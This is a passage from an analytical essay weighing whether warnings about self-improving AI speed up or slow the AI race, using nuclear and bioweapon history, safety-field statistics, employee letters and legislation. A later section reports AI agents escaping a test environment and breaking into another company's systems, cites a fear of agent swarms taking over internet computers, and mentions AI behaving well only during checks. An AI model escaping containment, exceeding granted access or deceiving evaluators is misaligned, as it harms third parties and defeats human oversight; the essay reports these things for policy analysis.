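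The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany, scientists wrote to the education ministry and the war office. Official research followed in both countries. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their academy.

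German scientists alerted their government because of a research paper written mostly with nuclear power in mind. In August 1939, Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinting that Germany was interested. The letter reached Roosevelt in October. It can't have given Germany the idea, because the German scientists had raised it with their government by then.

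Its effect on the United States is harder to judge. The approach led to a government committee, but Weart describes the committee as "all but inactive". At one of its rare meetings, in April 1940, the most that Szilard could get on secrecy was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves. Six months after the president received a warning about a rival's bomb from the most famous scientist in the world, the government had done very little. This counts somewhat against Karnofsky's fear that officials who hear of a dangerous technology rush to build it. They may do so only once they are frightened for other reasons and someone shows them that it will work. By Weart's account, the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima grew out of a British finding in the spring of 1940 that it was possible to isolate enough of the rare uranium-235 for an explosive.

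The letter therefore probably made only a modest difference to the American bomb, perhaps by starting some of the organizing earlier. Its purpose was also defensive, which makes it an awkward example for both sides of the argument. Szilard, who was among the most cautious people in physics, wanted to keep the dangerous results from dictators, but he also helped start the process that led the United States to build the weapon.

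### When the papers stop

Secrecy worked better for measurements than for the general idea. In 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi was angry when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to agree. German scientists did their own experiments later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is the best historical support for Anthropic's decision to release the headline of the METR assessment and redact the details.

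By the summer of 1940, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was screening every American paper on fission before publication, without government involvement. The censorship worked because the field was small and a few journal editors controlled what was published, but physicists elsewhere could see that the papers had stopped.

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, was serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army in 1942. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical notice, he came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had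 confirmed the Western project.

This is the backfiring Bostrom warned of, and Flyorov guessed right. But unlike Bostrom's imagined adversary, he already understood the subject. According to the notice, someone else might not have paid attention to the missing articles. The silence revealed a great deal to the few people who could have built a bomb, but nothing to those who had never heard of fission.

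The silence was also a signal because after 1939 physicists everywhere were expecting papers on the subject. In the mid-1930s, Szilard had patented his ideas about chain reactions and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. That secrecy alerted no one, because nobody was expecting such papers yet.

Even so, Flyorov's letter may not have made much difference. In February 1941, well before he wrote, the physicist Maslov had urged the government to organize military work on atomic energy (Maslov 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Maslov relied on recent research, most of it published abroad, so he had learned from what physicists published and not from their silence. Moscow also sent its spies a questionnaire on atomic weapons in the summer of 1941, and the British spy John Cairncross passed on secret documents from then on, according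 to Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, an essay on a blog about the history of espionage. In October 1944 the head of Soviet state security was still reporting on efforts to find out about uranium work abroad (Merkulov 1944, *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*).

The Soviet Union had good spies and good physicists, which gave it several ways to learn of the Western project. It would very probably have done so without Flyorov, though he may have helped get Stalin's attention, as Ishii's argument about the treaty may have helped persuade his generals.

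### What AI shares with the weapons

People who learn that a powerful rival is afraid of something have a reason to look into it, whether it is anthrax or AI. An acceleration warning from a frontier developer is in some ways stronger evidence than Cohen's bag of sugar, because the developer knows the technology from the inside. Anyone trying to persuade a minister or an investor can also use the warning as Zawahiri used a rival's fear, by pointing out that even the people who build AI are alarmed by how powerful it could become.

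The largest difference from the anthrax case is that AI companies advertise the prospect themselves. In 1999 no company was trying to sell anthrax to the public or telling shareholders that it would soon be very valuable. By 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies had long been predicting AGI, and Anthropic had put its own forecast about AI-assisted research into a share prospectus. Investors and rivals read prospectuses closely whether or not anyone has issued a warning.

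AI also earns money long before it becomes dangerous. Ishii and Zawahiri had to win over a superior because a germ weapon earns nothing and even people who wanted one were unsure of its value in war. In 1942 more than 1,700 Japanese troops died after overrunning an area that their own side had attacked with cholera, and Tsuneishi writes that the army general staff then lost all confidence in biological weapons. An AI company can sell each model and use the income to justify the next. Someone who had never read a warning would still have a strong commercial reason to use AI to speed up AI research, since it saves expensive engineers' time.

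Ambitious people also differ from Al-Qaeda in what they lack. Al-Qaeda had the idea by 1999 but lacked the skill, which no warning could supply. Someone who wants to build self-improving AI needs chips, money and researchers. A warning supplies none of these directly, though it can help raise the money, as DeepMind's search for investors suggests.

Silence would also be much harder to arrange among AI companies than it was among physicists. Breit needed the cooperation of a few editors and a few dozen physicists who were afraid of Hitler. An AI company has customers who expect to be told what its models can do, and rivals who would gain by speaking if it kept quiet. Joliot's team wouldn't trust a pact among a few laboratories in friendly countries, and AI companies have less reason to trust one another.

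### Obscure ideas and famous ones

Suppose an ambitious person would eventually come across an idea without any warning, at a random moment, and that people in that position come across it λ times a year on average. A warning then gives them an average head start of

*1/λ* years

If *n* ambitious actors are looking independently, and each would come across the idea λ times a year on average, the first of them would find it after an average of 1/(*n*λ) years. A warning that reaches them all brings the first discovery forward by only that much. That is ten years for two actors who would each come across the idea once in 20 years, and less than four days for 50 actors who would each come across it twice a year.

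A warning has a large effect on ambitious people when the idea is obscure and few people are looking, and a small effect when the idea is famous and many rivals are pursuing it. Biological weapons in the 1990s were in between, since the idea was old and public but few terrorists had thought much about it. Fission went from obscure to famous and widely pursued within about four months in 1939, between the first reports and the letters to the German ministries.

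The same reasoning applies separately to each group of readers. The head starts in the table are guesses for two kinds of ambitious reader, a technologist with money or skill and an official in a government that knows little about AI.

| Year | Other ways to learn that AI might improve itself | Head start for a technologist | Head start for an official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A few essays, mailing lists and conferences | 5 years | 20 years |
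| 2014 | Google's purchase of DeepMind, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | 2 years | 10 years |
| 2023 | ChatGPT and the public race between companies | 3 months | 1 year |
| 2026 | Companies' own announcements and press coverage | 1 week | 2 months |

In 2010, a warning could have mattered a great deal, but mostly to potential backers such as Tallinn, because DeepMind's founders already had the idea.

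The guess for 2014 is the most debatable. Altman's email to Musk suggests that Google alone might have led him to start a rival, even with no warnings. But without the warnings, it is hard to imagine a company promising to save humanity from the danger.

ChatGPT had removed most of the surprise by 2023. Millions of people had tried it, which was more convincing than reading an essay. The narrower idea that AI could take over AI research was less familiar, so the guess is three months rather than a few days. A year's head start could still matter to officials if they used it to start a national programme, though Roosevelt's idle committee shows that they might not.

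In 2026 an ambitious technologist learns almost nothing new from a further warning. It may still affect how strongly they believe that AI could speed up its own development, because a rival's fear is harder to discount than a rival's boast. It may also help them convince somebody else. The model leaves out both effects, which would be largest where officials still doubted that AI was close to improving itself, as Hsu thought leading researchers in China did.

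Stopping the warnings in 2026, unlike never issuing them, could also have drawn attention. Anthropic and its executives had been telling the public about self-improving AI for months. If they had suddenly gone quiet while their models kept improving, foreign intelligence services and rival companies would have had good reason to suspect, as Flyorov did, that something important had happened.

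## What researchers, funders, employees and lawmakers did

If cautious readers never acted on a warning, even a handful of new builders would be enough for it to do more harm than good. The premise that cautious readers never act is also easier to check than the others, because people who act leave evidence such as payrolls, signatures and laws.

### The size of the safety field

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed every organisation he could find that works on AI safety and estimated its full-time staff. He counted about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from his estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022.

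People at two of the organisations McAleese counted corrected his figures. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said its technical staff numbered about 18, not 10, and someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on the relevant risks. Together these corrections would lower his total by about 11. But the first critic also said that he had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which left out academics who do the same work without the label, and that he had missed many Chinese groups, so the true number is probably higher.

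Three government bodies employ about an eighth of the people McAleese counts in the field: 75 at the UK AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). None of the three existed before 2023.

The number of safety workers grew only about as fast as AI research, measured by authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that the number of NeurIPS authors rose from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025. There were about 42 safety workers for every 1,000 of those authors in 2022 and 43 in 2025, while the number of technical safety researchers per 1,000 authors fell from 31 to 23. Not all NeurIPS authors build AI, since many are students and some write about safety. But the comparison suggests that the general boom in AI accounts for much of the growth in both safety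 work and AI research.

About 240 of the technical safety staff work at organisations founded in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT came out, which also suggests that the AI boom enlarged the field. Some of the founders had been worried for years and found it easier to raise money once AI was getting more attention. Without the earlier warnings, though, there would have been hardly any safety field to enlarge.

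Demand for these workers was still rising in 2026. The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, in *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, cited a LinkedIn figure that hiring demand for AI safety jobs had grown by 91% in a year, though that category includes people who add safety features to ordinary products. In March, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

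### What brought them in

*How to become an AI safety researcher* describes interviews with people already in the field. Three said that reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had influenced their decision to enter the field, and three named the writing of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. All the interviewees knew of effective altruism or the related rationalist community, and most were active in at least one.

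Musk and Altman also reportedly read *Superintelligence* before they founded OpenAI, so the same warning seems to have reached people on both sides. This fits the idea that what readers do with the warning depends on what they already wanted. Like the founders' biographies, the interviews leave out people who read the book and carried on as before. If most recruits already belonged to a community that talked about AI risk, friends might have persuaded them without the book.

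By 2026, far more people wanted to work on AI safety than there were places for them. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks, had trained 446 people in four years. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 intake and about 120 received offers, according to one analysis. It is hard to say that the other 2,080 or so reduced the danger, though they could hardly be called passive.

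When the number of places is fixed, another good applicant mostly takes a place from someone almost as good. Suppose a new warning brings in 200 more applicants, and 11 of them win places. There are still 120 new researchers, and the intake is slightly better, by the difference between those 11 and the 11 they displaced. The warning would do more if it persuaded one funder to pay for 20 more places, or one experienced researcher to become a mentor. The value of each extra recruit had therefore fallen by 2026, as had the harm of telling one more technologist about self-improving AI.

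A 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni also suggests that the programme mainly makes people employable who were already willing to do the work. Asked how it had helped them, 32 mentioned research skill, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections. The respondents chose to take part in the survey and were probably the more successful graduates.

### Recruits who join the builders

Some recruits could end up speeding up AI instead. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 current and former members of nine fellowships and found that around 80% of former members still worked in AI safety. In reply to a reader, he estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, had joined frontier developers, not counting those explicitly on safety teams.

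On these figures, about 18 fellows work in safety for each one who works at a developer outside a safety team. Even if all of those 30 add to the danger, the group does net harm only if each does more than 18 times as much harm as a fellow in safety work does good. This is reassuring about the average recruit, but Clay made the estimates quickly, relied partly on AI tools and had no formal definition of safety work. He could also find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has moved to capabilities work has less reason to mention it.

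Nobody knows what these people would have done without the programmes, and Clay lists this among the questions his data can't yet answer. Developers would have wanted to hire many of the fellows anyway, so the programmes may have kept more people away from capabilities work than they sent there. Or they may have brought in people who would never have worked on AI.

The 80% figure is also problematic because it includes people on the developers' safety teams. If Tallinn is right that much of the safety community's technical research has helped capabilities, some of those people should be counted on the other side of the comparison. An earlier MATS survey found three graduates who described their own work as AI capabilities, but it would have missed any who did such work without describing it that way.

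The greatest worry is still the rare fellow who founds a major AI developer. Around 10% of MATS alumni have helped to found AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. Most of these companies are small and do the safety work they describe. But Anthropic also began by describing itself as a safety company, and within five years it was one of the two leading developers. If one of the fellows' start-ups took the same path, its effect could easily outweigh that of the 30 people in Clay's estimate.

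### What a ratio of money shows

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend a combined $725 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-term investments, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Philanthropic spending on AI safety was perhaps $110 million to $130 million in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Field Building Analysis*, a machine-written page that deserves some caution. Even if the true figure was twice that, the companies' planned spending is thousands of times larger.

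However, most of the $725 billion buys chips, buildings and electrical equipment, much of it to run existing products for customers. Safety research mostly needs people, and a good result costs little to copy. Another $100 million would nearly double the philanthropic total but would barely change Amazon's spending.

Public money could have a similar effect. One clause of the 269-page draft Great American AI Act, which two US House members published in June 2026, would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That is almost as much as all the philanthropists together gave in a year.

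Lawmakers can also require companies to fund safety work. If they made the four companies spend 0.1% of their planned investment on safety, that would raise $725 million, about six times the philanthropic total. So a few million dollars that helped pass such a law could matter more than the same sum in research grants.

Money limits what cautious people can do. Segye Ilbo quotes advertised salaries of $350,000 to $500,000 for alignment researchers at Anthropic, and $380,000 to $500,000 plus shares for a similar job at OpenAI. At $425,000 each, $120 million would pay about 280 people for a year, with nothing left for computing. A charity has to match such offers or hire people who will accept much less. The companies can therefore hire many of the researchers who entered the field because of the warnings, and choose which safety problems they study.

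People on both sides of the debate over AI regulation also put money into politics. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe Leading the Future, a political fund that began in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Less than three weeks before the November 2026 elections, the fund reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while funds that supported AI safety had become a major force.

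### More than a thousand employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

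The signatories responded to earlier warnings and added their own. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has a way to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

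More people signed at launch than McAleese had counted in the whole safety field a year earlier. The developers' staff made up only about a tenth of his total, so most of the signatories must be people he left out. Many of them build AI for a living, and several said so in their comments. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that no individual actor was willing to stop alone.

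John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the best reason for signing in public, which is that the statement helps to establish common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. In the race between two countries described earlier, each country races only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to race. A gloomy forecast can raise that estimate, and a statement by the rival's chief scientist can lower it. The estimate may not fall by much, because a signature doesn't bind the signatory's employer.

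Signing also required little sacrifice. Anthropic employees were agreeing with their own chief executive, and nobody had to give up a salary or stop work on a model. The signatories asked a government to act while their companies went on competing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, the day after the launch, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI, and describes a consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone.

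Any such effort would need the cooperation of Chinese researchers and officials, but they were not among the prominent signatories. One signatory at Anthropic, a foreign national, called an effort with American support existential for "the liberties of the free world". A Chinese official might well read that as framing the issue as a competition.

### Speaking out and slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis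 supported the essay, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

The same commentator reports that China's *Global Times* saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes mixed reactions among policymakers elsewhere.

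A slowdown could suit the companies that are ahead. Alberto argues that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier, and Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time without taking away their commercial advantage. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so some readers saw the essay as marketing. These motives can exist alongside real fear, but they make a company's call for caution weaker evidence that it is cautious than an action against its own interests would be.

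In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining a new model, the long first stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called the delay very substantial, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and that OpenAI had recently made similar delays. The same day, Altman and Brockman published an essay calling for limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people. Brockman had earlier given money to the fund that opposed regulation.

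Other insiders spoke as individuals. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning that, in Alberto's view, brought safety worries into the mainstream. Palisade Research, a safety non-profit, collected video testimony from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Arab 48's *باحثون يحذرون من سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who still works at DeepMind, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% or more.

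Those who testified also said that insiders are often ineffective, partly because companies tend to reward people who build more advanced models over people who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, said the company had split into increasingly separate groups, which made it harder to influence where the technology was going. People who join a developer hoping to steer it may face the same obstacles.

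Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies, disagreed with the letter's reasoning about competition. He argued that a company could reduce the risk through its own decisions, without treating everything as a problem for all the developers to solve together. Anthropic's delay partly supports his view, since the company lost weeks but kept its position. Kokotajlo reported that some leaders of AI companies think the outcome would be worse if they stopped while others carried on. This is the founders' old argument that careful people should go first, and it justifies matching any rival's speed.

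### Laws

California, New York and Illinois passed laws about frontier developers. Transformer describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency frameworks, and says that Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits of whether a company follows its own safety framework. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

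The draft Great American AI Act would have gone further than Illinois. It would have required every frontier developer to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, who would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough to deal with catastrophic risks. An aide to one of the bill's two authors said a later version would force companies to do what the auditor considered necessary.

Cautious people were divided over the bill because it would also have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Its supporters thought a federal system was worth that restriction and that waiting for a better bill would waste time. Its critics feared restricting the states, the only level of government in the United States that had passed anything. House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a success before the elections, and Transformer expected the bill to stall.

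No AI system had caused a catastrophe when legislators wrote these rules, so the idea of auditing for one must have come from people who predicted it. This is the best reason to credit warnings with some of the legislation, but those warnings may not have been about acceleration. A legislator could have been thinking of terrorists who use a chatbot to design a virus. Rules on transparency and audits also do little about self-improvement directly. They may reveal that a company is using its models to build their successors, but they don't limit how fast it can do so.

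Amodei's November proposal for a wait of 60 to 90 days is the clearest case of an acceleration warning leading to a specific legal proposal, though only a chief executive had made it and no legislature had adopted it. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that the standard it wants others to match is "woefully inadequate".

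Trump and the heads of six technology companies also signed an accord in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors, and leaves the industry to police itself. Trump opposed anything that might slow the industry down.

Competing companies that agree to slow down by holding back products may also break competition law. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination he wanted would need government support for this reason. By November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were advising AI companies on this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, so lawyers at least thought such agreements were a practical possibility.

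### Warnings and incidents

Much of this followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later disclosed similar but less severe cases of its own. People may have been reacting to the break-in rather than to any warning, and the order of events helps to distinguish the two.

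| 2026 | What people did | Had the break-in become public? | Did it slow a developer down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Unions, churches and campaign groups signed a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI | No | No |
| By June | Illinois passed its audit law, and Anthropic asked for an option to slow or pause | No | No |
| 28 July | AI company employees published their letter | Yes, a week earlier | No |
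| August | OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development | Yes | Yes |
| September | Amodei published his essay, and companies signed the accord | Yes | Not directly |
| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Yes | Yes |

The state laws, Anthropic's first call for a way to slow down and the declaration in the first row can't have been reactions to the break-in. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) had endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Future of Life Institute. Many of those groups probably cared more about jobs or children than about self-improving AI.

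It is harder to tell what prompted the letter. CNN reported that it came a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and the disclosure probably persuaded some people to sign. But the organisers very likely started work before then, because a week is little time to agree a text with senior staff at several rival companies and gather more than a thousand names. The text is also about automating AI research and doesn't mention the break-in.

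Every step that slowed a developer down came after the incident. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) says that the incident prompted OpenAI's pause. According to Arab 48, several of Kokotajlo's former colleagues privately told him afterward that they shared his worries. Three years of warnings had not made the same companies pause. Amodei says the warnings hadn't moved him because he thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. He compared studying them to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

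Amodei concedes that the break-in is easy to dismiss, since it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. It worried him because AI was improving so fast that he thought a similar swarm of agents could, in 6 to 12 months, take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Someone who had never heard that AI might speed up its own development could have seen the break-in as a security failure at one company.

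Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 engineers would demand a slowdown after hearing only a warning, 30 after hearing only of the break-in, and 150 after hearing of both. Without the warning there would be 120 fewer of them, and without the break-in 130 fewer, so most of the response depends on each. The warnings may therefore have mattered even though people acted only after the break-in. Warnings may have much of their effect later, when something happens that people need help to interpret.

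An ambitious reader can start a company as soon as a warning convinces him, but a cautious one may wait years for an event that makes other people listen. A comparison of the two that ends too early would miss much of the good that warnings do. The delay still does harm, because the builders keep working in the meantime.

### Active but perhaps ineffective

Very few cautious people do anything beyond holding an opinion. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites a finding that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. That is well over 150 million worried adults, but only a few thousand people work on safety or signed the letter. Most cautious readers are passive in this sense, but so are most ambitious ones. If "passive" means inactive, the premise that cautious people are passive is plainly false, given the safety field, the letter,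 the political funds and the state laws. The premise has to mean that too few cautious people act to matter.

The argument that their actions are ineffective is much stronger. AI progress sped up during the year in which cautious people did the most. If METR is right that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before, a year brought as much progress as about 99 weeks at the old pace, a gain of 47 weeks. A six-week halt to all of Anthropic's progress would cancel about 11 of those 47 weeks, or roughly a quarter, and the company delayed only one stage of one model.

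Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the safety researchers, the letter and the essays. Perhaps OpenAI would have paused for less time after the break-in, or not at all. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter and later wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios. A scientist who had heard for the previous decade that such worries were silly would have been less likely to write that.

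The elections of November 2026 made binding rules on AI more likely. Wiblin reports that Democrats won 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, and he guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing. He supports regulation and may overstate AI's role. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a tactic for blocking bills by prolonging debate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

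Wiblin thinks both parties might support whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports to Congress, and rules to stop foreign governments from stealing trained models. He also expects majorities for tighter controls on chip exports to China. In December, lawmakers were negotiating to put three such export measures into a defence bill that had to pass before the end of the year. The Business Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported them, and that a security scandal involving the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had added to the pressure.

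Export controls could help with a slowdown, because the United States would have less to fear from pausing if China were further behind. Wiblin also argues that they would strengthen the US position in negotiating a treaty. But they restrain a rival without limiting how fast American developers can go, so a lawmaker who had heard only that AI is powerful would vote for them just as readily as one who understood why haste is dangerous.

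## Whether the wording of a warning changes who responds

Two lawmakers can hear the same warning, and one remembers that AI will be powerful while the other remembers that haste could harm everyone. If the wording partly explains the difference, writers could do less harm and still give warnings. People who take this middle position accept that some warnings have led readers to build AI, but they blame particular messages and audiences, and think careful writers can choose better ones. Karnofsky has given the most detailed advice on how to do this.

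### What Karnofsky asks writers to add

Karnofsky would rather people didn't spread the message that powerful AI is important and may be near unless they also put real effort into explaining the ideas that would make a reader hesitate. A warning that AI could speed up its own development always contains that message. He doesn't ask writers to leave it out, because he thinks people need to understand it before they can do useful work on the problem.

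The main warning is that AI could harm the people who build it, which weakens the case for building it first. People tend to dismiss this idea as science fiction, perhaps because films such as *The Matrix* have made it so familiar. Karnofsky therefore wants writers to explain how an AI could end up with dangerous goals, so that readers don't think the writer is lazily treating machines as human.

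He also warns that reassuring tests can mislead. His example is Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean for a professional cyclist until his hidden use of performance-enhancing drugs came out. This warning probably matters most for ambitious readers, who might believe in the danger but still plan to build quickly and check for problems afterwards. That plan fails if an AI can behave well during the checks and badly the rest of the time.

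In some of his other messages, he says that developers should show a system is safe before they deploy it, and that companies may have to do things that make little commercial sense. He also wants to change the mood. He writes that the right reaction to "This could be a billion-dollar company!" is excitement, but the right reaction to the possibility that this is the most important century is to feel slightly sick and sit down. He suggests that detailed, believable descriptions of how strange the future could be might discourage people from rushing towards it, though he is "not at all sure".

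His preference for regular readers over "viral blasts" limits how many people a writer can reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post reaches 100,000 people, of whom 40,000 take in only that AI will be powerful and 1,000 also understand why haste is dangerous. In the same time, the writer could have had 50 long conversations, leaving 10 people with only the first point and 30 with both. The post gives far more people both points, but it does net harm if each half-informed reader does more than a fortieth as much harm as a well-informed reader does good. For the conversations to do net harm, each half-informed person would have to do more than three times as much harm as a well-informed one does good.

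Several people who replied to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted shorter messages. One, posting as freedomandutility, proposed saying that AI could be very powerful, that building it too quickly could be dangerous, and that society should therefore fund a lot of safety research first. This reader thought that adding more detail would do more harm than good because it would slow the message down. Lizka, who chose which posts the forum featured, distinguished dumbing an argument down from distilling it. She pointed out that anyone can watch an impressive demonstration of a new AI system, but the reasons to worry about it are in technical texts that few people read, so without good short versions the exciting half of the message reaches more people.

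Another reader, Ardenlk, pointed out that people who learn one specific way an AI could acquire harmful goals may think the problem is solved once engineers have fixed that one. Karnofsky agreed. Writers who follow his advice therefore have to be concrete enough for readers to believe them, while making clear that the example is only an example.

### Choosing the readers

Karnofsky gave his series on the most important century an unexciting title and waited for podcasts to invite him. He also discussed at length the problems of overemphasizing competition, and ended the series with a piece against being too "action-oriented". Nobody can say whether this worked, because there is no version of the series with a more exciting title to compare it with.

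One objection is that a writer can't limit a public text to one audience. A title affects who opens an essay, but anyone can open it, and any reader can retell it under a different title. Zawahiri learned about anthrax from warnings that American officials gave to Americans. In his September essay, Amodei asked companies and governments to slow down, and a Chinese state newspaper read the essay as an attempt to hold China back.

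A writer can still change the ratio of ambitious to cautious readers. If a dull title loses half of the ambitious readers and a tenth of the cautious ones, the remaining audience is safer, but this helps only if the lost ambitious readers don't learn of the idea elsewhere. When few people had heard of it, those readers might not have. By 2026 they almost certainly would, so choosing readers through a title had become nearly useless.

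Writers have more control over what can be quoted from their warnings. An official who wants money for a national AI programme needs a sentence that supports it, and the line about authoritarian states in Amodei's second essay would work for this. If an essay says only that self-improving AI could escape the control of whoever builds it, the official has to leave out most of the argument to use it, and a colleague who checks the source will notice.

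### Succeeding too early

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some people who shared the concern thought this success might have come too soon. They guessed dangerous AI was more than ten years away, perhaps more than twenty. If so, by 2028 the public would have seen many useful products and some ordinary harms, but nothing close to extinction, and the politicians who had spoken up would look silly. It would then be harder to get anyone to listen, even though the danger might be just beginning.

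Some people recommended saying plainly that nobody knows when AI that could speed up its own development will arrive, and that it may well take more than a decade. They also recommended working with researchers who study present harms such as biased algorithms, because those researchers would look right in the meantime. Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so hardly anyone would conclude that the warnings had been empty. The counterargument was that people who benefit from seemingly harmless AI will be quick to accuse those who worried of having delayed something wonderful.

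An expert whose warning doesn't come true loses more trust if the warning was more definite. Suppose an expert gives an event a 60% chance of happening by a stated date, and a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert understands the subject. The listener would put the chance of the event at 60% if the expert does and 10% if not. If the date passes without the event, the listener's trust in the expert falls from 50% to 31%. If the expert had said 20%, it would have fallen only to 47%. But a hedged warning is also less likely to make anyone act.

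By late 2026 this worry looked weaker than it had in 2023. AI had improved quickly, legislators had passed some laws, and the break-in at Hugging Face had given people a real event to cite. But the worry applies more to acceleration warnings than to general warnings about extinction, because acceleration warnings tend to have short timelines. If no swarm of agents has taken over the internet's computers by the end of 2027, many people will remember that Amodei said 6 to 12 months and forget that he said only that it could happen.

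### Race messages against danger messages

Karnofsky's advice assumes that people who read about danger respond differently from people who read about rivals. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the closest test, a survey experiment on Americans from several years before ChatGPT. The researchers told every respondent that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some respondents then read a short news article. In one version, a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. A third repeated that warning and added a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

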